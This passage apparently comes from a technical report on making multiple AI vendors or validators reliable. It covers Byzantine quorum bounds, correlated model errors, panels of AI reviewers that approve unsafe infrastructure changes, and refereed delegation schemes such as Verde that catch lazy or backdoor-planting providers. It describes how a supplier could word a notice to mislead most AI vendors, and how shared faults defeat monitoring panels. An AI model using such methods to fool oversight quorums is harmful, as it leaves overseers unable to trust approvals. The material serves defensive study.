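The inequality *n* > 3*f* + 2*u* has a close precedent in *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022), a family of agreement protocols for mixtures of faults, with which He and Yu compare their work. *Basilic* requires *n* > 3*t* + *d* + 2*b* for *t* Byzantine participants, *d* "deceitful" ones and *b* that only crash or omit messages. If there are no deceitful participants, the two formulas have the same form. He and Yu stress that a mistaken vendor isn't a crashed one, but for mutual agreement both raise the required number of participants by the same amount. Their safety condition is more distinctive.

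Agreement is the strongest of the three guarantees because it holds whenever at most *f* vendors are Byzantine, however badly the honest ones read the notice. Safety and liveness hold only while the limits *e* and *u* are not exceeded. If each limit has a 1% chance of being exceeded, both limits hold with a probability of at least 98%.

### When vendors produce their own answers

He and Yu's theorems concern validators that vote on one proposed result, as GenLayer's do. In that setting, *e* and *u* can vary separately. A validator that approves almost everything raises *e*, while one that rejects almost everything raises *u*.

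A vendor that returns its own date can hurt the company in both ways with one mistake. If it reads the notice as 29 March, the wrong date gains a vote and the right date loses one. He and Yu treat answers of this kind as an extension and prove no separate quorum theorem for them, but they give a formula for mistakes that count towards both limits. The formula applies here if each vendor signs one answer and the company has a reliable canonical form for dates.

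Suppose one vendor may be Byzantine, so *f* = 1. Two honest vendors share an error and return 29 March, while another errs alone and returns 1 April. At most two honest vendors return the same wrong date, so *e* = 2. In total, three honest vendors do not return the correct date, so *u* = 3.

Accounts and the bank can be sure of agreeing only if *n* is greater than 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. The company therefore needs ten vendors, compared with four if all the honest ones were right. With ten, the only possible quorum is six. The right date is certain to get six votes, and 29 March can get at most three, including the Byzantine vendor's. With nine vendors, the quorum would still have to be six, because two groups of five might have only the Byzantine vendor in common, but the right date would be certain to get only five votes.

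A single buyer has nobody to disagree with, so it can drop the agreement condition. The paper by He and Yu doesn't cover this case, but its other two conditions give *n* > 2*f* + *e* + *u* = 7. The buyer therefore needs eight vendors and a quorum of four, compared with three vendors and a quorum of two if the honest ones never erred. The earlier formula for wrong and silent vendors, 2*w* + *s* + 1, also gives eight. Three vendors may support the same wrong date, so *w* = 3. The one that errs alone does no more harm than a silent vendor, so *s* = 1.

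The same calculation gives these minimums for other mixtures of honest mistakes, always with one Byzantine vendor. The single-buyer column is again calculated from He and Yu's inequalities, not taken from their paper.

| Honest vendors that err | *e* | *u* | Vendors for mutual agreement | Vendors for a single buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Two, with the same wrong date | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
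| Three, with three different dates | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Three, two of them with the same date | 2 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Three, all with the same date | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 |

With three mistaken vendors, mutual agreement takes ten vendors in total, whether or not the mistakes match. A single buyer deciding alone needs fewer vendors when the mistakes differ than when they match, and so has more to gain from choosing vendors that err in different ways.

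Accounts and the bank could also manage with eight vendors as long as the estimate of *e* is right, since only the right date can then reach four votes. But suppose the notice misleads four honest vendors into the same error instead of two. The Byzantine vendor can then sign 2 April for accounts, joining the three remaining honest vendors to make four votes, and sign 29 March for the bank, joining the four misled vendors. Accounts books one date and the bank uses the other. With ten vendors and a quorum of six, the two departments might both accept a wrong date or get none, but they could not accept different dates, even if the estimate of *e* is wrong.

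If the company had counted all four unreliable vendors as Byzantine, the classical bounds would have required 13 vendors for mutual agreement and nine for a single buyer. He and Yu's distinctions lower those requirements to 10 and eight.

### Counting model families instead of vendors

A buyer may know which vendors are likely to fail together, but a single number for shared errors leaves this out. Cryptographers represent such knowledge with an adversary structure, which lists every set of participants that could be faulty at the same time, along with all the smaller sets inside it. *Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025) describes the usual limit of *f* faults as the special case in which the list contains every set of up to *f* participants.

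Hirt and Maurer extended the classical bounds to lists of the sets of participants that may fail together. According to *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, results that had required fewer than a third of the participants to be faulty were extended to lists in which no three sets together include everybody. Fitzi and Maurer later found agreement protocols for this condition that remain efficient as the group grows. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a task requires *f* < *n*/*d* when only the number of faults is limited, then with a list it requires that no *d* sets together cover the whole group.

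Agreement fails when three sets cover the pool because of the three-party impossibility. If the vendor, accounts and the bank each ran the programs from a different set, a scheme that worked for the pool would let these three parties tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

Suppose a company hires twelve vendors, four on each of three base models, and all the vendors on any one model may fail together. These three groups cover the whole pool, so the vendors can't be sure of reaching agreement. Hiring a hundred vendors on the same three models wouldn't help, but four vendors would be enough if each used a different model.

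Counting model families can also make agreement possible in a lopsided pool. Suppose nine of the twelve vendors use one model and the other three each use a different one. A limit based only on the number of faulty vendors would have to allow for nine faults, which requires 28 vendors. But if only one of the four models can fail at a time, the twelve vendors are enough, because no three of the model groups together include every vendor. This holds provided that a quorum means support from all the vendors on three of the four models, not a fixed number of votes.

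*Byzantine Stable Matching* uses a list in which the participants form two groups of equal size, each with its own limit on faults. Its condition for agreement holds if fewer than a third of one group can be faulty, even if every member of the other group can be. A company with four well-audited vendors, at most one of them faulty, could therefore add four unknown vendors without making agreement impossible. A threshold based only on the total number of faults would have ruled this out, because five of the eight vendors could be faulty.

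Tolerating a dishonest vendor as well as a failed model requires more variety in models. Twelve vendors spread evenly over four models are not enough, because each set of possible failures can include one model's three vendors plus one other, and three such sets can cover all twelve. Ten vendors spread evenly over five models are enough, even though there are fewer vendors, because each set then has at most three vendors and three sets cover at most nine.

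These conditions concern sets that may misbehave in any way, including equivocation. An attacker who controls a model might make the vendors that use it equivocate by sending different dates to different recipients. If the model only misreads the notice, its vendors all send everyone 29 March, and the impossibility result doesn't apply. He and Yu's agreement condition covers this milder case.

A single buyer can work with three model families even if an attacker controls one of them. The buyer accepts a date only if vendors from two families return it. The attacker's family can't supply both votes, and the other two families can supply them without its help if they read the notice correctly. The buyer's condition is that no two sets on the list together cover the pool, which corresponds to the 2*f* + 1 bound. If one further vendor may be dishonest, the buyer can require at least two votes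 from outside the family that supplies the most.

The method's reliability depends on the list's accuracy. Agent Cards don't name the base model, so the buyer may put two vendors in different families when they belong in one. Model families aren't independent either, with measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between them. A list that allows only one model to fail at a time therefore omits cases where the same notice misleads two models.

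### How few faults can reach a deciding group

Vendors that use different models may still depend on the same source of information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, preprint, September 2026) proposes counting underlying faults instead of voters. Its measure, the "structural epistemic cut" (κ), is the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to decide the vote.

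To find κ, an analyst lists the possible root faults, such as a stale database or a broken tool, and notes which reviewers' judgments depend on each. Every reviewer also has a private fault that affects nobody else. The analyst then looks for the smallest set of faults that together affect enough reviewers to approve an action.

In He and Yu's main example, five reviewers vote on a change that needs three approvals. Three of the reviewers rely on the same stale monitoring data. That one fault affects enough reviewers to decide the vote, so κ is 1 even with five voters. If only two reviewers relied on that data, κ would be 2, because a second fault would have to affect a third reviewer. With five separate sources, κ would be 3.

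The company could face the same problem with a scanned notice. If three of its five vendors use the same service to turn the scan into text, and the service reads "3 March" as "8 March", all three return 7 April, even if they run different models and make no reasoning errors.

Adding voters can't increase κ if the number of approvals required stays the same. The three reviewers with stale data can still approve the change even if there are twenty reviewers instead of five. To raise κ, the organiser has to give one of the three a separate source or require more approvals. If four of the five reviewers must approve, the change passes only if a second fault occurs alongside the stale data, so κ rises to 2. But two slow or overcautious reviewers can then block a good change.

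He and Yu also prove that discovering another shared dependency can lower κ or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose two reviewers must both approve, and each queries a different online service. κ is 2 if the analyst's list of faults goes no deeper than the services, but it falls to 1 if the analyst adds a database that both services use.

This makes κ easy to overstate. He and Yu's comparison gives κ = 2 to three copies of one model that use separate data, when two approvals are enough, but their list for that comparison leaves out faults in the model. They point out that a fault in the shared model would reach all three copies and reduce κ to 1. They count unknown connections as shared, but an analyst can do this only for connections that come to mind.

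Under stated assumptions, κ is a lower limit on the number of listed faults that must occur before the reviewers approve something unsafe. One assumption is that every mistaken approval traces back to a fault on the list. He and Yu warn that κ is not a probability of safety. A pool with κ = 1 may be safer than a pool with κ = 2 if its one weak point fails once in a century and the other pool's two weak points fail every week.

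The measure also covers only safety. If three vendors have separate sources and all three must match, κ is 3, the highest possible value for three voters, even though any one of them can prevent a result.

### Can a buyer measure *e* and *u*?

He and Yu recommend estimating the two limits from tasks with known answers. The company could send its vendors old notices whose payment dates it has confirmed. For each notice, it would record the size of the largest group of honest vendors that returned the same wrong date, which gives *e*, and the number of honest vendors that failed to return the right date, which gives *u*. It would then set each limit high enough to cover nearly all the notices, and add a margin to account for the limited sample size.

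To be 95% confident that more than two honest vendors share an error on fewer than 1% of similar notices, the company must test about 300 notices and find no such case. For 0.1%, it must test about 3,000 and again find none. He and Yu say that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one unsafe result in a million.

Error rates and pairwise correlations are easier to collect, but they don't determine *e*. The table shows two ways three vendors could err on 100 notices. In both, vendors that err on the same notice return the same wrong date.

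| Notices out of 100 | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each vendor is wrong on | 10 | 10 |
| Any given pair is wrong together on | 4 | 4 |
| All three are wrong on | 4 | 0 |
| At least two are wrong on | 4 | 12 |

The two patterns have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations, but a buyer that requires all three vendors to match accepts four wrong dates under pattern 1 and none under pattern 2. If it requires only two to match, it accepts four under pattern 1 and twelve under pattern 2. The buyer therefore has to measure how groups of vendors fail together, using groups the size of its planned quorum.

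The measurements also go out of date. He and Yu suggest that they expire after 30 days, or immediately if a vendor changes its model, its tools or the documents it consults. A company that buys from closed vendors may not hear of such a change, so He and Yu also suggest sending test questions continually to detect it. For 3,000 notices and ten vendors, each renewal would mean paying for 30,000 answers, which only a buyer with a very large volume of work could justify.

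When the measurements lapse, He and Yu propose that the system pass decisions to people or use a stricter quorum, such as *n* − *f*. In the ten-vendor example, nine answers would have to match. This quorum protects against a wrong date even if seven honest vendors share an error. But only six votes for the right date are certain, so the company would often get no answer.

He and Yu's definition for a whole class of tasks requires *e* to hold for the worst task in the class. A sample of old notices shows how vendors do on typical tasks, so it may greatly underestimate *e*. On some of the general-knowledge questions described earlier, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. For a pool of those models, *e* would have to be 37, and no quorum could satisfy the conditions.

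The gap matters most when somebody chooses the task deliberately. The supplier may write the payment notice, and it would like to be paid early. It can buy the same vendors' services, test different wordings, and send the company one that makes most of the vendors count from delivery. Every vendor remains honest, and *e* may have been accurate for the sampled notices, but this notice came from a different source. As He and Yu acknowledge, an average-case estimate fails against such an adversary. Either the limit would have to hold for every notice the supplier could write, or the company would have to include in *f* any vendor that a wording can mislead. Both are difficult if one wording can mislead every vendor.

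The measurements can be useful before they are precise enough for a guarantee. If ten vendors return the same wrong date on five of the first fifty old notices, the company already knows that it can't rely on a quorum of six of them.

### What He and Yu have tested

The July preprint reports no experiment with real models. It illustrates the calculation with invented figures for seven validators, one of which may be Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, He and Yu assume *e* = 5 and *u* = 2. Safety then requires a quorum of seven, but liveness allows at most four, so no quorum works. For seven validators from three model families, they assume *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, and a quorum of five works. The example shows how much it would help to have smaller values of *e* and *u*, but it doesn't show that mixing model families produces them.

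In the September preprint's simulation, a shared fault made three reviewers approve unsafe actions 97.3% of the time when they had the same model label and 96.8% when they had three different labels. Giving the reviewers separate evidence reduced the figure to 6.7%. Once a fault reached them, the reviewers failed at random with fixed probabilities that He and Yu had set. The results therefore confirm that the software works as programmed, but they are not evidence that different real models would be equally misled by the same bad data.

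He and Yu have also written 120 test tasks for real models, 80 of them unsafe. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A faulty monitoring service reports no activity, while two other sources correctly show that people are using the copy. The tasks would let researchers directly compare different models given the same evidence with one model given different evidence. The preprint includes no results from running the tasks on real models.

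The only test with real models comes from He and Yu's earlier design, Semantic Quorum Assurance, in which validators vote on changes to cloud systems. It uses a risk score, rather than *e* and *u*, to set the number of validators for each proposed change. The score rises with the number of resources affected, the privileges needed, the sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of undoing the change. Missing evidence raises it further. Low-risk changes go to two validators, medium-risk ones to four and high-risk ones to seven.

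A fixed procedure picks validators whose past errors have low pairwise correlation and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. It weights each approval by the validator's record and by a confidence score based on past results. Validators in certain critical roles can veto a change if they are confident enough. Validators cannot make changes themselves. A separate program, the "execution gate", repeats the selection, checks the signatures and carries out approved changes.

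The veto favours safety over liveness. One faulty or overcautious validator in a critical role can block a change that all the others approve.

Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% to 0.3% in a test of 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times, so about two of the system's 600 trials ended in an unsafe approval. The system also rejected fewer safe changes than the single agent did, 3.1% against 8.7%. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and wrote the rules that decided which were unsafe, so the test may miss hazards they didn't think of.

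They then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Configuration | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.3% |
| Without confidence weighting | 2.1% |
| Without vetoes | 3.7% |
| Without the diversity requirement | 6.9% |
| With generic instead of specialised roles | 14.8% |
| All validators on one model | 21.0% |

A panel of identical models did no better than the single agent, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about shared errors. The full system did better than the panel, but some of that improvement may come from better models rather than diversity. The identical validators all used a small, fast model, whereas the full system could also draw on two leading ones. Specialised roles also had a large effect, which a buyer could reproduce by giving vendors different instructions, even without knowing which models they run.

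He and Yu next resampled the recorded votes to simulate validators failing together more often. The system approved 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75, and 8.4% at full correlation. These results suggest that most of the protection survives moderate correlation, though they come from existing votes rather than a new test of the models. The system's selection rule also compares validators only in pairs, and He and Yu concede that it may miss failures that appear when three or more err together, as in pattern 1 above.

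Two researchers, He and Yu, wrote all three papers. They work under the name OpenKedge and present the papers as parts of one research programme. The July preprint has 23 references, seven of them to the pair's own preprints from the preceding few months. The lack of independent work matters less for the inequalities, which a reader can check by hand, than for the claim that a buyer can estimate *e* and *u* well enough to rely on them. Nobody outside the programme appears to have tried to estimate them, and He and Yu have not yet published estimates for real vendors.

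## Refereed delegation and the case where one honest vendor is enough

He and Yu's impossibility proof applies to rules that only count endorsements. A buyer with an exact test of the answer can overrule any number of vendors, and for some kinds of work the buyer needs to apply that test to only one small part of the job.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to use refereed delegation for any program that a computer can run efficiently. A client with little computing power gives the same program to several servers. If they return the same output, the client accepts it. If the outputs differ, a referee, which may be the client, finds a single step on which the servers disagree and runs only that step. The client is sure to get the correct output as long as at least one server is honest.

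### Ten questions and one calculation

Suppose the company hires vendors A and C to work out the interest on 1,024 late invoices. Both run the same program, which adds one invoice's interest to a running total at each step. A's final total is EUR 61,340 and C's is EUR 61,430. C went wrong at step 700, but the company knows only that the totals differ.

Both vendors' totals start at zero but differ after step 1,024. The referee asks each vendor for its total after step 512. If the totals match, the vendors diverged in the second half of the steps; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Each further question halves the remaining range.

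| Question | Total after step | A and C | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | agree | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | agree | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | agree | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | agree | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | agree | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | agree | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | agree | 700 |

The vendors now agree on the total after step 699 but disagree on the total after step 700. The referee calculates the interest on invoice 700, adds it to the agreed total and sees that C is wrong. A program with a million steps would take 20 questions, and one with a billion would take 30.

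C can't escape by lying to the referee. If it gives a false total for step 512, the search moves to the first half, and C has to defend a false step there instead. Wherever the search ends, the two vendors accept the same starting point and claim different results, and A passes the check because it ran every step correctly. (The search may not find the *first* such step, since a cheat can return to the right total and leave it again, but one is enough.)

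In a real program, the state after each step includes everything in the computer's memory, which is far too much to send, so the servers send a hash of it instead, a short code like the digests that PBFT compares. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin that does this for ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a method for a restricted class of computations that needs only one round of messages.

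### Why *f* + 1 vendors are enough

If at most *f* vendors are faulty, any group of *f* + 1 vendors includes an honest one. The company treats vendors with the same output as one party and has the parties dispute two at a time, with the loser dropping out. The party with the honest output never loses, so it is the only one left after at most *f* disputes.

Suppose four of five vendors have taken a bribe and return EUR 61,430, while the fifth returns the correct total, EUR 61,340. A majority vote would accept the false total by four to one. The referee rules for the fifth vendor after one dispute.

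| Faults assumed (*f*) | Mutual agreement, unknown delays | Single buyer who counts | Single buyer with a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

One honest vendor is enough only if the company can set a deadline that every honest vendor is certain to meet, both for the result and for each of the referee's questions. Suppose C has returned its false total and A has not replied. If the company accepts C's total, it may be ignoring an honest vendor that is slow. If it waits and A is faulty, it may wait forever. Without a deadline, the company can wait for only *n* − *f* replies, and at least one of those has to be honest, which brings *n* back to 2*f* + 1. With that many vendors, it could count matching answers instead of using a referee, as long as the honest vendors all return the same answer.

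### Verde and the training of neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning, where a client wants to train or run a neural network on rented computers it does not trust. A lazy provider might stop training early and return a rough result, and a malicious one might plant a backdoor in the model.

A training run consists of many steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Verde first finds the training step at which two providers' results diverge. Hashing the full state of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so the providers do it only at checkpoints. The referee compares, for example, 20 checkpoints, picks the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and has both providers rerun that interval with finer checkpoints until only one step remains. Verde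 doesn't simply halve the interval each time, because sending a few dozen hashes at once is quicker than requesting them one by one. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each provider repeats less than 6% of the training in a dispute. With 100, the figure falls to about 1%, but the saved checkpoints take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

Verde then looks inside the disputed step, which consists of operators such as matrix multiplications in a fixed order. Each provider lists its operators with hashes of what went into each one and what came out. The referee goes to the first entry where the lists differ, and there are three possibilities:

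1. The providers describe different operators. The referee looks up the right one in the client's specification of the model.
2. They name different inputs. The referee checks which input matches an earlier result that both have accepted.
3. They agree on the operator and its inputs but not on the output. The referee runs that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

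### Making different machines give the same sum

All this assumes that two honest providers get bit-for-bit identical results. But the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the rounding, as with hosted language models. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor split them differently, so an honest provider could lose a dispute because of its hardware.

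Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations wherever it affects the result. In matrix multiplication, for example, each entry in the product is a sum of many terms. RepOps lets the processor compute different entries in parallel and in any order, but always adds the terms within an entry in the same sequence. This reduces parallelism, which makes the computation slower. The table shows the extra running time compared with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework.

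| Model | Processor | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

A client that guards against one faulty provider also pays for two runs, so running Llama-8B under this scheme costs about four times as much as a single ordinary run. The main alternative, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, needs only one provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program.

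The figures are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, because RepOps works on one processor at a time and only with 32-bit numbers. Vendors spread big models over many processors and usually use shorter numbers to save memory.

Reproducibility is also easy to overestimate. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a "tractable engineering problem" and cites a test in which 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical output. But *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size as well as how servers split long prompts and reuse earlier work, and found mismatches in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service that settles disputes by running the model again, explains that one differing bit is enough to make honest disagreement look like dishonesty.

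The alternative is to tolerate small differences. In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), one provider runs the model and others have a limited time to challenge the result. A dispute again narrows to one operator, and the referee checks whether the provider's output lies within the rounding error that the operator could cause. On Qwen3-8B, this adds only 0.3% to the running time when nobody challenges the result. But worst-case rounding limits are loose, and up to 2.4% of deliberate attacks on Qwen3-8B stayed within them and succeeded. Limits based on measured rounding errors are 100 to 1,000 times tighter and stopped every attack, but *TAO* applies them through a small committee with an honest majority, so the last step again needs 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

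Both systems also require the referee to know the program. Verde's referee has the model's structure, its starting weights and the training data, and *TAO* is meant for models whose weights and structure are public. An AI vendor that keeps its agent private discloses none of this. Yao and colleagues suggest that closed providers could reveal hashes of their models to approved parties, so an auditor might one day referee where the buyer can't. For now, these systems suit a company that rents computers to run an open model of its choice, rather than one that hires a vendor's private agent.

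### Proof that a program ran

If at least one provider is honest, the client can conclude from a ruling by Verde's referee that the winning provider ran the stated program on the stated data, but not that the program's output is true.

Suppose the company specifies an open model, a prompt and a random seed, and sends the payment notice to A and C. A runs the model as instructed, and the model counts the thirty days from delivery and gives 29 March. C skips the model, has a clerk read the notice and returns the right date, 2 April. The referee traces the dispute to one operator, correctly finds that C's claimed output is false and awards the case to A, even though A's date is wrong.

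The company also gets only one reading of the notice, however many providers it hires.

A referee needs some access to the right answers to judge whether a claim is true. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies how little access may be enough to decide which of two models is more accurate. The learner has two helpers who know the right answers, and at least one of them is honest. In the simplest version, the learner picks random test cases and asks both helpers for the right answer and each model's answer. If the helpers disagree on any value, the learner checks one disputed value itself and from then on believes whichever helper was right about it, so it needs to check only one value instead of hundreds.

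A company could compare two vendors this way by having them audit 500 old notices. Each auditor would list the correct payment dates, and the company would read only one notice on which they differed. But the scheme defines an honest helper as one that never errs, so careless mistakes like Vendor C's are a problem here, as they are in a vote. If the dishonest auditor has falsified ten dates and the honest one has misread an eleventh, the company may happen to check the eleventh and reject the better list.

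### Which parts of an agent's work a referee can check

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman also note that the known protocols for refereed delegation are geared towards "fully specified deterministic computations" whose inputs the verifier can read in full. The interest calculation and the addition of thirty days to 3 March meet both conditions.

A formal proof is an even easier case, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every line of a proof written in a suitable language, can test the whole answer. The buyer doesn't need a second vendor to expose a mistake. A rejected proof does no more harm than no answer, so if up to f vendors may fail to return a valid proof, f + 1 vendors are enough. The buyer still has to state the theorem correctly, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

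Much agent work consists of calls to tools, which are harder to referee. Suppose a vendor looks up an exchange rate and logs the request and the reply. If the service keeps its old rates, the referee can repeat the request for the same date. If the service signs its replies, the referee can check the signature, which proves that the service gave that rate but not that the rate was accurate. If the service does neither, the vendor could have invented the reply. Two honest vendors that asked an hour apart may also have received different rates, and the referee would have no reason to rule against either.

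Live web pages fail the second condition because the referee can't read what the vendors read. The page may have changed since they read it, or the site may show different visitors different prices. The company can fix this by saving a copy of the page and sending it to every vendor, which makes the page a fixed input, like the notice. But an agent limited to saved pages can't search for better ones, and everyone has to trust whoever saves the copy.

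Some disputes require judgment. Suppose the contract makes payment due "thirty days after completion" but doesn't specify whether completion means delivery or acceptance. If A and C both set out their reasoning in steps, a referee can narrow their dispute to that one word, but it has no computation to run that would settle the meaning. A person still has to decide, although reading one clause is less work than reading the whole contract.

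Even this narrowing works only if the vendors follow the same steps. In refereed delegation, both servers run the same program, so if their states differ after step 512, one of them has made a mistake. Two agents may reach the same date through different steps, so a mismatch halfway doesn't show that either is wrong. The company could prescribe the steps, but that would make the vendors' readings more alike, as the detailed specification did in the UCLA programming experiment.

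In markets where people bet on real events, a vote can take the referee's place. Polymarket, one such market, sends disputed questions to a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token vote on how to read the evidence. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that strong language models with access to public information closely matched the final outcomes of these votes. A model could therefore plausibly stand in for the voters, but the models were compared with votes, so the result doesn't establish how often either was right. The models couldn't predict from the wording of the rules which questions would be disputed. A company may have the same trouble telling in advance which contracts need a human reader.

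### When no dispute arises

Verde first compares the providers' final hashes. If they match, it reports no dispute, and the referee doesn't check any steps. If both vendors in the interest example had made C's error, the company would have accepted EUR 61,430 immediately. Checking one randomly chosen step would have had about a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the mistake. The referee needs an honest vendor's disagreement to locate such a small error with so little computation.

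If all the vendors are wrong in different ways, the disputes eliminate all but one, and the company accepts the remaining vendor's wrong output. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They want a large market of providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by sharing a data centre. They also want providers that take part in disputes to be paid.

The condition is still much weaker than the one for voting, which fails when a majority shares an error. On the questions about Colombian law, a referee that could recognise the right answer whenever at least one of the 15 models gave it would have removed about nine tenths of the majority vote's failures. The test's designers could recognise the right answers because they had the answer key.
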